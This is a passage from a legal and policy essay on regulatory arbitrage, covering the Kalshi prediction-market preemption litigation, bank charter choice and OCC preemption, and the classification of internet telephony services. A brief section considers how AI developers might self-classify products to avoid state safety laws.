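If the contracts are swaps, Kalshi then relies on the words "exclusive jurisdiction". Porter reads those words in light of their history. A patchwork of state rules on futures led Congress to create a single federal regulator in 1974, and a state ban on a contract traded on a federal exchange would bring the patchwork back. The Act also preserves state law for trades off the exchanges, which suggests that Congress meant a different result for trades on them. Porter therefore found both field preemption and obstacle preemption.

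Whether federal law preempts state gambling law depends largely on how a court defines the field. Porter defined it as trading on federally licensed exchanges, which the federal government has regulated in some form for a century. Roth agreed that federal law occupies that field but considered it too narrow to settle the case, because it overlaps with gambling, which the states have policed for even longer. She would have applied the presumption against preemption, and she thought the brief mention of "gaming" in the 2010 act fell well short of overcoming it.

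The Ninth Circuit agreed with Kalshi that the Act expressly displaces state regulation of swaps traded on a designated contract market. Reports of Nevada's victory tend to obscure this holding, though Kalshi's spokeswoman correctly stressed it in The Nevada Independent's *Federal appeals court allows Nevada to ban Kalshi and other prediction markets*. Nevada won because the court decided that sports contracts aren't swaps.

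The Sixth Circuit's *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026) is more damaging to Kalshi. On 25 September a three-judge panel held that the company hadn't shown its sports contracts to be swaps. It also held, in the alternative, that even if the contracts are swaps, the Act does not displace Ohio's or Tennessee's gambling laws, expressly or by implication. A new CFTC definition of swaps could undermine the first holding but wouldn't affect the second.

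The states' best argument is that Congress normally says so when it wants to override something as old and visible as state gambling law. *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory made this point in Maryland's favour in the Fourth Circuit's ruling of 17 November. The special rule also gives the states some support. It lets the CFTC prohibit contracts on activity that is illegal under state law, so the Congress that wrote it expected state prohibitions to still matter.

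States banned or licensed gambling long before the 1992 federal law against state-authorised sports betting, and Nevada's regulator says the state has overseen sports betting for more than 70 years. Katten therefore gets the history wrong in objecting that states received authority over gambling only in 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down that law.

Kalshi's strongest reply is the statute's text, which makes federal jurisdiction over swaps "exclusive". A swap is still a swap if a state calls it something else, so a court that accepts that the contracts are swaps needs a good reason to let fifty states license or forbid them. The Third and Ninth Circuits could not find one. The Fourth Circuit's majority judges, Gregory and Thacker, found different reasons and wrote separately, which let Kalshi claim that there is "no unified coherent legal argument" against it. That claim has some truth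 in it, although Kalshi is not well placed to make it after losing in three courts out of four.

The impossibility argument has mattered less so far. Kalshi can obey both Nevada and the CFTC by turning away customers in Nevada, and the Ninth Circuit rejected its claim that it could not. That might change if a valid federal rule required exchanges to admit customers from every state, since Kalshi could then no longer comply with both Nevada and the CFTC. The Defiant's *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling* (2026) reports that the CFTC is pressing exchanges to ease their geographic restrictions.

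### How the CFTC changed sides

The CFTC, which fought Kalshi over election contracts, now supports it over sports contracts. In 2024 the agency proposed barring event contracts on elections and sporting contests outright, but it formally withdrew the proposal in February 2026 (CFTC, 2026). Around the same time, it withdrew a staff warning about the risk of state action over sports contracts, and it then filed a brief in the Ninth Circuit claiming exclusive jurisdiction (Dechert, *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*).

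In late October the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two co-founders with felonies. The agency has since also sued Louisiana.

Utah's criminal charges put pressure on the people who choose the federal label, because Kalshi's founders can't treat a conviction as a business expense. Kalshi will argue that the charges fail for the same reason as any other state enforcement, so the outcome still depends on whether federal law displaces Utah's.

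On 4 December the CFTC approved a final rule amending Rule 40.11, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The rule grew out of the CFTC's June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). According to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming*, the proposal would require the agency to find a contract contrary to the public interest before prohibiting it, and would give the agency 90 days to review a contract that might involve gaming or another listed subject.

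If the final version keeps that requirement, the amendment removes one of the two main grounds for Nevada's position. The Ninth Circuit relied partly on the flat ban in Rule 40.11 and, according to Freshfields, noted that the June proposal wasn't yet final. Without the ban, Judge Lee's doubt about the statute would need an answer. But the court's reading of "swap" would survive because it rests on the Act, not the rule.

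It is hard to predict how much weight judges will give the CFTC's new definition. Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, federal courts no longer defer to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous. But when Congress has expressly given an agency power to define a term, as it did with "swap", courts are supposed to respect that choice within limits. The states will reply that a power to refine a definition doesn't let the agency add a whole industry that Congress left out. The CFTC's change of position since 2024 won't help its case either.

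### The Supreme Court petitions

New Jersey asked the Supreme Court on 2 September to review its loss, in petition 26-299 (NPR, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*, 2026). Ohio and 38 other states urged the justices to take the case, as did the National Football League and the Cabazon Band, a Native American tribe with a stake in the gambling business (Tupikova, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, 2026). By 9 November, three petitions from two of the appeals court cases were pending, and the Fourth Circuit has since added to the disagreement.

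CoinLab's *Kalshi asks Supreme Court to deny New Jersey's petition* (2026) reports that Kalshi opposed the petition on 7 December, arguing that the CFTC's new rules make review premature. The argument isn't frivolous, because the October proposal bears directly on the definition that divides the courts. Delay also benefits Kalshi by keeping its New Jersey injunction in place and giving a friendly regulator time to finish the rules.

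Vladeck treats Supreme Court review as inevitable. That seems right, because the same contract is protected from state law in New Jersey but subject to it in Ohio, and a second appeals court agreeing with the first would not change that. Because of the Sixth Circuit's alternative holding, new CFTC definitions alone are also unlikely to end the conflict.

### What licensed sportsbooks did

Sportsbooks had the most to lose from Kalshi because they had spent years collecting licences and pay state tax on bets that customers can now place elsewhere. FanDuel and DraftKings both launched their own event-contract apps in December 2025. At first they offered sports contracts mainly in states where ordinary online sports betting wasn't legal, such as California and Texas, which let them reach new customers without undercutting their licensed business.

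Nevada's regulators, however, regard sports contracts as unlicensed gambling and don't want their licensees selling them anywhere. In November 2025, shortly before the launch, both companies therefore gave up their plans for licensed betting in Nevada. Kalshi had no state licences to lose, but for a company whose business depends on them, the cost of restructuring (R in the earlier formula) includes any goodwill it loses with its existing regulators.

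The CFTC's October exclusion makes it safer for a company to sell bets under a state licence in one state and near-identical contracts under a federal licence in a neighbouring one, because the company need not fear that the bets are illegal swaps. If Kalshi wins at the Supreme Court, the same company could question why it should keep paying New Jersey's 19.75% tax.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers have no equivalent of the swap label. Kalshi could point to a statute that defines a federal category and gives a regulator exclusive jurisdiction over it, and to a licence from that regulator. No federal statute creates such a category or regulator for AI models in general. A developer that declared its chatbot a federally regulated product would have no agency to certify it to, and a state court would have no federal text to weigh against the state's safety law. The administration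 also lacks such a statute in its lawsuits over state AI laws.

Congress could close this gap, and the Kalshi cases suggest what would follow. A federal AI act might give an agency exclusive jurisdiction over "general-purpose models" and let developers certify their own products. A company that sells a therapy chatbot would then have a reason to certify it as a general-purpose model, to escape state rules on mental health care. The state would answer that the product is therapy whatever the developer calls it. A court would have to decide whether the chatbot belongs in the federal category and, separately, whether Congress meant to displace state rules on health care at all. Kalshi's experience suggests that courts would disagree for at least two years.

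The timing of this dispute should worry people who care about AI safety. Kalshi listed its sports contracts the day after a filing, and nearly two years later no appeals court has issued a final judgment on them. If the contracts should not have been allowed, the harm is mostly financial, and a state can later recover taxes and fines. But nobody can recall a dangerous AI model once its weights are public. If Congress lets AI developers classify their own systems, it would be wise to require the agency to review the most capable models before release, and to keep state law in force until the review is complete.

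## Banking: choosing a charter to choose a regulator

Kalshi's claim to federal treatment depends on a disputed definition, but a bank can get that treatment without a dispute because Congress offers it a federal charter. A charter is the licence under which a bank exists, and it determines the bank's main supervisor.

Congress created national charters in 1863, and the states went on issuing their own. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. State banking departments charter state banks and supervise them together with a federal agency, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it hasn't. Both kinds take deposits, write mortgages and issue credit cards.

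The OCC funds itself almost entirely with fees from the banks it supervises, and larger banks pay more. State banking departments also charge fees in proportion to a bank's assets, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC examine state banks for free, according to *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013). A bank that switches charters therefore takes its fees with it. Small banks tend to prefer state charters, partly because the fees are lower, and large banks with branches in many states tend to prefer national ones. Some very large banks have switched more than once. JPMorgan Chase and its predecessor moved their lead bank from a national charter to a state one and back between 1996 and 2010.

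### Exporting an interest rate

The National Bank Act lets a national bank charge the interest rate allowed in the state where it is "located". In *Marquette National Bank v. First of Omaha Service Corp.* (1978), the Supreme Court had to decide where a bank with customers in another state is located. The First National Bank of Omaha issued credit cards to people in Minnesota, which capped card interest at 12%. Nebraska allowed 18% on the first $999.99 of a balance. On $800 owed for a year, the Omaha bank could collect $144 in interest, compared with $96 for a Minnesota bank.

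Marquette, a Minneapolis bank that had to follow the lower cap, wanted the courts to apply it to its Omaha rival too. The justices ruled unanimously for the Omaha bank because it was located in Nebraska, no matter where its cardholders lived. They accepted that this would weaken state usury laws, which limit interest, and left the problem to Congress.

Within two years, inflation had pushed banks' borrowing costs above many states' interest rate caps. Citibank was losing money on its credit cards in New York and looked for a state that would let it charge more. South Dakota repealed its cap in 1980 and invited Citibank in. Federal law then required such an invitation before a bank holding company could open a bank in another state. Citibank moved its card business to Sioux Falls in 1981.

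Suppose a bank borrows at 15% and a cardholder's home state caps interest at 12%. The bank could charge the cardholder 20% by lending from South Dakota.

| | Under the home state's cap | From South Dakota |
|---|---|---|
| Interest the customer pays | $240 | $400 |
| What the bank pays to borrow the $2,000 | $300 | $300 |
| Left for the bank, before defaults and running costs | −$60 | $100 |

The customer pays $160 more for the same card. The cap wasn't protecting borrowers very well either, since no bank would lend at a loss for long.

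Moving worked for Citibank because a federal statute ties the interest rate a bank can charge to the bank's location and overrides the law of the customer's state. A farmer selling pork in California has no such statute to rely on, so moving wouldn't help. A state that kept a low cap on interest rates mainly put its own lenders at a disadvantage. Delaware passed a law much like South Dakota's in 1981.

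In 1980, Congress also gave federally insured state banks the right to export interest rates, but it let states opt out. Colorado opted out effective July 2024, and banks have fought in court over whether the opt-out covers loans that banks in other states make to Coloradans.

### Lending through a partner bank

A lender without a bank charter normally needs a licence in each state and has to obey each state's interest-rate cap. Many avoid the caps by working with a bank. One of them is Upstart, a California company whose AI models predict whether applicants will repay and help set the price of their loans. A borrower applies on Upstart's website, and a partner such as Cross River Bank, which has a New Jersey charter, makes the loan. The bank may keep the loan or sell it within days, often to investors, and Upstart earns fees.

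For example, the model might price a $10,000 loan at 28% when the borrower's state caps licensed lenders at 18%. If the full balance stays outstanding for a year, a licensed lender could collect $1,800 in interest, while the partner bank could collect $2,800 as long as the bank's own state allows that rate.

Critics object that in some of these arrangements the bank lends in name only. They argue that the technology company is the "true lender", and that the state's cap should apply, if the company designs the loan and finds the borrower, and it or its investors soon take on nearly all the risk. Many courts look for the party with the "predominant economic interest" in the loan. Under that test, a bank that sells the whole $10,000 loan after three days is in a weak position, much weaker than if it kept half until the borrower had repaid. Upstart warns investors in its annual reports that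 a court could accept a true lender claim. The company's use of AI may add to the risk, because judging who will repay is much of what a bank is supposed to contribute.

In October 2020 the OCC tried to resolve the matter with a rule that treated a national bank as the lender if it was named as the lender in the loan agreement or funded the loan. Congress repealed the rule the next year. Colorado settled with two other online lenders, Avant and Marlette, in 2020, letting them continue to offer loans at rates of up to 36% if their partner banks met conditions on oversight and funding.

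Investors who buy the loans face a related objection. In *Madden v. Midland Funding* (2015), the Second Circuit federal appeals court held that a buyer of a national bank's credit card debt could not rely on the bank's right to export its interest rate. In 2020, the OCC and the FDIC responded with rules that if a rate is lawful when the bank makes the loan, it stays lawful after the loan is sold. Those rules remain in force, but they don't determine who made the loan.

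### The Comptroller's 2004 rules

Around 2000, states began passing laws against predatory mortgages, such as those with heavy penalties for early repayment. In 2003 the OCC declared that federal law preempted Georgia's law for national banks. In January 2004 it adopted a rule that freed national banks from state laws on the terms of credit generally. The agency argued that the growing number of state laws imposed large compliance costs, especially on smaller banks that operated in several states.

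JPMorgan Chase, HSBC's US arm and Chicago's Harris Trust all switched from state to national charters in 2004 and 2005. They moved about $1 trillion in assets, and the fees on them, to the OCC. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that preemption attracted them. JPMorgan was merging with Bank One, whose main bank already had a national charter, so it had to choose between the two systems anyway.

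National banks also wanted protection for the companies they owned. Wachovia Mortgage, which had no bank charter, gave up its Michigan registration after becoming a subsidiary of a national bank. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that Michigan could not license or inspect it. A mortgage company bought by a national bank could therefore escape state supervision without changing its loans or customers.

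The states regained some power to enforce their laws against national banks in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009). New York's attorney general had asked several national banks for lending data to check for racial discrimination, and the OCC maintained that only it could enforce such laws against them. The Court held by five to four that a state may sue a national bank to enforce a valid state law, but may not demand its records outside a lawsuit. The limit on records made enforcement harder, because a state often needs them to know whether it has a case.

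### The Dodd-Frank test and *Cantero*

Congress made preemption harder in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The National Bank Act now preempts a state consumer finance law only if the law discriminates against national banks or "prevents or significantly interferes with" a bank's exercise of its powers. Congress took that phrase from *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), in which the Supreme Court set aside a Florida law that stopped national banks from selling insurance in small towns. The OCC must apply the test case by case and support its conclusions with substantial evidence. Dodd-Frank left rate exportation in place, but it ruled out field preemption under the National Bank Act and reversed *Watters*, so subsidiaries must obey state law again.

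The main dispute over the new test concerns interest on mortgage escrow accounts. Lenders often use these accounts to hold money they collect in advance for a homeowner's property tax and insurance. New York requires lenders to pay at least 2% interest on that money, which comes to $80 a year on an average balance of $4,000. Bank of America paid Alex Cantero and other New York borrowers no interest, and they sued.

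The Second Circuit ruled for the bank in 2022, reasoning that a state may not control how a national bank uses its powers, however mild the control. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach because Congress had required that a state law "significantly" interfere with those powers. It told lower courts to compare the state law with those in its earlier cases. In those cases, the Court had found that New York interfered too much by barring national banks from using the word "savings" in advertisements, but had accepted Kentucky's law on taking over abandoned deposits. A duty to pay 2% interest doesn't closely resemble either law, and the justices declined to say whether it interferes too much.

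Lower courts have since disagreed with one another. The First Circuit upheld Rhode Island's escrow law in September 2025, and the following month the Ninth Circuit ruled against Flagstar Bank in a case about California's law. On 5 May 2026 the Second Circuit found, for the second time in the same case, that New York's law was preempted (Moore & Van Allen, *Irreconcilable Differences*).

In dissent, Judge Pérez pointed out that federal lending law itself requires lenders to pay interest on some escrow accounts as state or federal law prescribes, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Second Circuit on Remand in Cantero* (2026). It would be strange for Congress to refer to these state laws if it thought they significantly interfered with banking. The OCC replies that the provision covers many kinds of lender, so Congress could have meant to preserve state law only for lenders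 other than national banks. That reading is possible, but the provision does not exempt national banks.

### Federal rules issued during the lawsuits

In May, the OCC issued its *Preemption Determination* (OCC, 2026) without waiting for the Supreme Court to rule. The determination concludes that federal law preempts New York's escrow law and thirteen similar ones. A companion rule, *Real Estate Lending Escrow Accounts* (OCC, 2026), writes banks' escrow powers, including the flexibility to decide whether to pay interest, into federal regulations.

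Together, the two rules give the OCC a nearly automatic argument for preemption. If a national bank's federal power includes the choice to pay nothing, any state law that requires payment conflicts with that power. The agency says it is only recording powers banks have long had, but it could use the same method against almost any state consumer law by defining the power as the freedom to do what the state forbids. Courts will have to decide whether Dodd-Frank's requirement of *significant* interference still limits preemption when the regulator defines the power.

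California and nine other jurisdictions sued in August to overturn both rules, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues to Block Trump Administration's Unlawful Handout* (2026). The Supreme Court had refused to hear the Rhode Island case in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Rule on Interest-on-Escrow Preemption* (2026). But on 5 October, after the Second Circuit's ruling, it asked the Solicitor General for the federal government's views in *Flagstar Bank, N.A. v. William Kivett* (2026). Law360's *Justices Seek Trump Admin's Views In Escrow-Interest Fight* describes the request as covering a set of cases.

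Whether federal banking law preempts state law may depend on who is in office. As bankregblog noted in *Supreme Court to Hear At Least One National Bank Act Preemption Case*, the OCC and the Solicitor General took opposite views of preemption in 2021 and 2023.

New York, 25 other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief supporting the borrowers' new petition, *Alex Cantero v. Bank of America, N.A.* (2026). South Dakota and Delaware joined the brief, although they have gained more than any other states from letting banks export interest rates. A state can welcome the jobs that come with a bank's headquarters and still want national banks to obey its consumer laws.

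The OCC had even more influence on a dispute over card payments in Illinois. When a customer pays by card, the merchant's bank pays the customer's bank an interchange fee and passes the charge on to the merchant. Illinois passed a law banning this fee on the tax and tip parts of a bill. On a restaurant bill with $10 of tax and a $20 tip, a 2% fee on those amounts would be 60 cents.

In February 2026 a federal district judge declined to block the fee ban, partly because card networks, rather than the banks, set the fees. The banks appealed. Fintech and Digital Assets' *Illinois Interchange Fee Law Maxes Out After Permanent Injunction and Legislative Postponement* (2026) reports that on 24 April the OCC announced a rule confirming that national banks may charge fees that a third party sets, which removed the judge's main reason. The OCC also issued an order declaring the Illinois law preempted.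 The appeals court sent the case back so that the judge could consider the OCC's actions.

Illinois argued, among other things, that banks had not shown that their federal powers include receiving these fees (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The judge still issued a permanent injunction in June, and the state postponed the law. Retailers then sued two federal regulators on 12 November, hoping to revive it (Bramwell, 2026, *Retailers Sue Federal Regulators in Latest Drama*).

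### Evidence on lenient state examiners

Banks can choose between state and federal regulators, which makes it hard to compare how strict the two are. If state banks fail more often, their examiners may be lenient, or riskier banks may prefer state charters. Agarwal and his co-authors avoided this problem by using a rotation that federal rules set for many state banks. State examiners take turns with examiners from the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, usually 12 or 18 months apart, and the bank doesn't choose who inspects it next.

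Federal and state examiners rate a bank's safety on the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). The rating affects how much the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether regulators approve its mergers. In a study of ratings from 1996 to 2010, federal examiners rated the same banks worse than state examiners did, by about a third of the amount a bank's rating typically varied over time.

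| Rating changes | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower profits under federal examiners, though their lending didn't grow more slowly. Some began to adjust their books in the two quarters before a federal examination.

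States were most lenient when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in a state's unemployment widened the gap between state and federal ratings by about 50%. States that spent more on training had smaller gaps. The study found no sign that examiners favored banks in the hope of being hired by them, since fewer examiners moved into finance jobs in lenient states. State examiners were more lenient with larger banks, which pay higher fees. That is consistent with a fee motive, but larger banks are also harder to examine and employ more local people.

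The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), objected to an early draft, arguing that state and federal examiners often work together, so researchers can't attribute a rating to just one of them, and that a harsher rating isn't necessarily more accurate. The first objection does little to weaken the findings, because the results held when the researchers left out the larger FDIC-supervised banks, whose examinations were joint, and cooperation between examiners should make their ratings more alike.

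The second objection is more serious because answering it requires evidence that the federal examiners were right, and the paper offers only some. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was associated with a 40% higher chance of later severe distress, after controlling for the bank's past ratings and for how much the examiners disagreed regardless of direction. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't establish cause, and that the ideal number of troubled banks isn't zero. Examiners' individual judgement also matters a lot, and *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) examines how it adds noise to the ratings.

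The study also can't compare state examiners with the OCC. Its rotation sample excludes national banks because a single agency examines them, which leaves no second rating for comparison, as American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* explained. A bank that switches from a state charter to a national one leaves both the state examiners and the stricter federal examiners whom the study observed.

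### Evidence from the 2004 preemption

The OCC's 2004 rule offers a test of the effects of federal leniency, because it exempted national banks from state mortgage laws that still applied to many of their competitors. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2017) compares counties before and after the rule, based on national banks' share of mortgage lending and whether the state had a law against predatory lending.

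Preemption increased annual lending by 11% between 2004 and 2006. This increase was associated with a 3.3% rise in annual house price growth and a 2.2% rise in employment in businesses that depend on local customers, such as shops and restaurants. A sharp decline followed. The extra credit reduced late payments during the boom, probably because struggling borrowers could refinance or sell, but increased them during the bust.

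These results depend on the assumption that the counties would have followed similar paths without the rule, but national banks might have been expanding fastest in places that were about to boom anyway. The comparison with states that had no such laws helps, because a nationwide expansion by these banks should have appeared there too. But it can't rule out a local cause that happened to affect the same counties. The study doesn't attribute the whole housing crisis to preemption, since house prices also soared in states that had no predatory lending laws to preempt.

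*Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2016) found that after the rule, national banks in states with predatory lending laws made many more loans with prepayment penalties than national banks in states without such laws. Their competitors responded by offering other risky terms that the state laws didn't restrict, such as interest-only payments. The rule therefore also affected borrowers who never dealt with a national bank.

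Ding, Quercia, Reid and White (2012) compared defaults on mortgages from lenders that the OCC had exempted from state law with defaults on mortgages from lenders that still had to obey it. Their work began as the University of North Carolina report *Preemption Effect* (2010). They found that in states with strong laws, the exempted lenders' loans had a higher risk of default after preemption. This is more direct evidence about borrowers than county house prices, but it has a similar weakness. The exempted lenders may have started to seek riskier customers for reasons unrelated to the rule, and researchers can adjust only for risks that appear in the loan data.

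The OCC usually replies to critics that national banks made only a small share of subprime loans, the mortgages for people with poor credit. Independent mortgage companies made many more, and states had the power to police them. This is a good response to the claim that preemption alone caused the crisis, but it doesn't address the narrower finding that lending became riskier where the OCC removed state limits.

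### The case for uniform national rules

The OCC defends preemption by arguing that a bank can offer one product across the country more cheaply than fifty versions of it, and that customers share the savings. Its May 2026 determination cites a case study of Iowa, which repealed its requirement that lenders pay interest on escrow accounts. Before the repeal, lenders had recovered most of the interest through higher fees for arranging mortgages. Lower-income borrowers paid more in extra fees than they received in interest.

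If that result is right, some of these laws harm the people they are meant to help. A commenter submitted the study, but the OCC says it relied on no technical studies or data in reaching its conclusion. The agency treats preemption as a question of law and sees no need to show that a state law costs banks money, since the cost would vary with the size of the bank and economic conditions. This approach makes the rules more predictable, but it makes the promised savings hard to check. State banks and non-bank lenders already pay escrow interest in the same states, which suggests the practical burden is modest.

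John Dugan, who was Comptroller from 2005 to 2010, warns in *The national bank charter is under assault across the country* (2026) that the dual banking system could begin to crumble if states succeed in weakening preemption. Milhorn replies in *The national bank charter is under assault?* (2026) that the national charter remains strong and that the OCC is defending it aggressively. Milhorn has an interest in the dispute because he leads the state supervisors' association, but the OCC's actions in 2026 support his claim. Dugan's argument is stronger when applied to laws that would force a bank to redesign a product in each state than when applied to a requirement to pay 2% interest.

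### Lenient federal supervisors

Uniform rules protect customers only if the federal supervisor enforces them. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, left the supervision of the OCC and the Federal Reserve by becoming a thrift, a type of savings bank. Its new supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), another federal agency funded by fees. Agarwal and his co-authors cite a federal inquiry's finding that Countrywide wanted to escape the OCC's scrutiny of its property appraisals and the Federal Reserve's criticism of a risky type of mortgage.

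The OTS also supervised Washington Mutual, which supplied as much as 15% of the agency's fee income. Its collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. Congressional investigators blamed delayed action and conflict between the OTS and the FDIC. An early draft of the Agarwal study used the failure to introduce its findings about state examiners, and CSBS pointed out that no state regulator was involved. Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act.

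CSBS also cites the minutes of a November 2008 FDIC meeting about rescuing Citigroup. The FDIC's chair, Sheila Bair, asked how the bank's liquidity, its ability to pay its debts on time, could have a middling rating of 3 when the OCC was close to shutting Citigroup's national banks. Dugan, then Comptroller, answered that the rating anticipated the rescue they were about to approve. Bair replied that the FDIC didn't rate other banks that way.

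Either state or federal regulators can therefore be the more lenient. State examiners gave softer safety ratings, while the OCC was more permissive on mortgage terms. A bank looking for lighter treatment needs to know which regulator is more lenient on the part of its business it wants to protect, and that can change with the economy or the next Comptroller.

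## Broadband and internet telephony: a category that leaves no federal rules

A telecommunications company can sometimes place its service in a legal category with almost no federal rules, whereas a bank that changes its charter still has a supervisor. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications by wire and radio, has argued with companies for decades over which services qualify. Companies in the category also hoped to escape state regulation. Internet telephone companies largely succeeded, but broadband providers did not. Courts have let California regulate how broadband providers handle traffic and New York limit what they charge poorer customers.

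### Two categories in the 1996 act

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 defines "telecommunications" as sending information of the user's choosing between points the user picks, "without change in the form or content". A company that offers this to the public for a fee provides a telecommunications service, "regardless of the facilities used". A company that offers a way to store, transform, retrieve or otherwise process information over a telecommunications link provides an information service.

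| | Telecommunications service | Information service |
|---|---|---|
| Typical example | An ordinary phone call | Access to stored files |
| Federal duties | Title II of the Communications Act: reasonable prices, no unfair discrimination, connection with other networks, payments to the universal service fund, privacy, disability access, help with lawful wiretaps | None of the Title II duties |
| State regulation | Yes, for service within the state | Disputed |

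The universal service fund subsidises phone service in remote areas and for people on low incomes, along with internet connections for schools and libraries.

Congress largely copied these categories from the FCC, which in 1980 had separated "basic" services from "enhanced" ones that process data. The FCC left enhanced services mostly unregulated because new competitors could enter that market easily. The Congressional Research Service's *Stepping In* (2025) describes the Communications Act as setting up a dual system for ordinary phone service, in which federal and state regulators are each responsible for part of the business.

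### Avoiding the charge for a phone call

In the early 2000s, long-distance companies paid local companies a per-minute access charge to pick up and deliver calls. Information services didn't owe access charges, even when they used local equipment in much the same way.

The payments between companies varied widely, though the local companies did basically the same work in each case. Goldfarb (2005), in *Intercarrier Compensation*, gives averages from 0.1 cents a minute for calls to internet service providers to 5.1 cents for in-state calls to small rural phone companies. Some individual rates reached 35.9 cents.

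AT&T found a way to pay less to deliver long-distance calls. A customer dialled 1 and the number on an ordinary phone. The caller's local company passed the call to AT&T and collected an access charge. AT&T then converted the call into internet protocol (IP) packets, carried it over its internet backbone and converted it back. Long-distance calls normally reached the recipient's local company on special trunk lines, which triggered a second access charge. AT&T instead delivered these calls over local business lines at a lower rate.

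*FCC Under Pressure on VoIP* (Long, 2004) cites an unnamed industry source who put the local rate at 0.07 cents a minute and the access charge at about half a cent. At those rates, AT&T would pay $700,000 instead of $5 million on a billion minutes of calls. The company was paying the large regional phone companies about $9 billion a year in access fees, so it had good reason to reroute even a small share of its calls. Small phone companies had more to fear, because access charges supplied up to 70% of their revenue.

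In October 2002, AT&T (2002) asked the FCC to declare the calls exempt from access charges. It argued that the charges were well above cost, that it had invested heavily in carrying voice over the internet, and that the FCC had deliberately left internet telephony alone while the technology matured. The last argument had some support, because the FCC had written in 2001 that internet telephony was exempt from access charges.

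The FCC took 18 months to refuse AT&T's request, in *Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (FCC, 2004). It reasoned that a call that begins and ends in the ordinary phone format undergoes no "net" conversion, so AT&T was selling a telecommunications service. Customers used the same phones, paid the same prices and got no new features. An exemption would also have encouraged other carriers to convert calls just to avoid the charge. The FCC's chairman, Michael Powell, wanted very light regulation of internet telephony but would not let a company escape its duties "simply by dropping a little IP in the network".

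The FCC's remarks in 2001 help AT&T less than they seem to, because an agency can't repeal its own rule with a passing comment in another document. AT&T's complaint about the charges themselves was stronger. Commissioner Michael Copps called the patchwork of rates "an open invitation for abuse". But AT&T had stopped paying the second charge while some competitors kept paying it. The FCC left local companies to sue for the unpaid money and didn't decide whether AT&T owed it.

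AT&T also tried to change the category of its prepaid calling cards by playing a recorded advertisement before each call, which it claimed turned the call into an information service. The FCC (2005) rejected this claim because customers bought the card to make calls and had no choice about hearing the message. AT&T had also routed calls within one state through equipment in another and claimed that they were interstate. By its own figures, the company had avoided $160 million in universal service payments since 1999 and $340 million in in-state access charges since November 2002.

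In both disputes the FCC looked at the service from the customer's side. That is a good defence against arbitrage, because a company can reroute a call much more easily than it can persuade customers that they are buying something new.

### Vonage and Charter

Vonage sold phone service to people who already had broadband. A customer could plug a Vonage adapter into any broadband connection and keep the same number, so someone with a Minneapolis number might call St Paul from a hotel room in Chicago.

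Minnesota's Public Utilities Commission treated Vonage as a phone company and ordered it to get a state certificate, file its prices and provide emergency calling (Mondaq, 2004). Vonage asked the FCC to preempt the order, arguing first that it sold an information service (Davis Wright Tremaine, *U.S. Court of Appeals Affirms FCC Order Preempting State Regulation*, 2007).

In November 2004 the FCC ruled for Vonage on a different ground. Converge Digest reported that the agency found no practical way to separate Vonage's in-state calls from its interstate ones, so Minnesota could not regulate the in-state calls without also regulating the interstate ones. The FCC expressed no opinion on whether Vonage had to obey general state laws, such as those on fraud, tax and advertising. It also postponed deciding which category Vonage belonged to (FCC, 2004).

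In 2007, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order in *Minnesota PUC v. FCC*, in an opinion by Judge Bye. Vonage had escaped state phone regulation without winning the label it asked for. By then, however, the FCC had imposed federal duties on services like Vonage's. In 2005 it required them to provide emergency calling, and in 2006 it required them to pay into the universal service fund.

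The 2007 ruling left out "fixed" internet telephony, which works only at the customer's home. A company can tell which of these calls stay within the state, so the FCC's reason for protecting Vonage doesn't apply. *Eighth Circuit Upholds FCC Order Preempting State Regulation of VoIP*, a commentary by WilmerHale, a law firm that had filed a brief for the big phone companies, predicted that disputes over fixed services would multiply.

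Charter, a cable company, later moved its internet telephone accounts from a subsidiary that also sold regulated services to a new affiliate. Erickson (2018) wrote for the Eighth Circuit in *Charter Advanced Services (MN), LLC v. Nancy Lange* that Charter did this to reduce its state regulatory burden. Minnesota tried to regulate the affiliate as a phone company, and Charter sued.

The FCC had declined for well over a decade to classify internet phone services like Charter's, so the court classified Charter's itself. A box in the customer's home turned the voice signal into IP packets. If the call went to a traditional phone, Charter's equipment then converted the packets into the older format. Erickson held that Charter was "transforming" information and therefore provided an information service. He then ruled against Minnesota, relying on a sentence from the 2007 opinion that any state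 regulation of an information service conflicts with a federal policy of nonregulation.

Judge Grasz dissented, pointing out that AT&T's rejected service had also converted calls to IP and back. The only practical difference was that AT&T's first converter sat in its own network and Charter's sat in the customer's home. On the majority's reasoning, AT&T could have escaped federal and state phone rules by moving its converter into customers' homes. The same service would also become regulated again once every phone network used IP, because no call would need converting.

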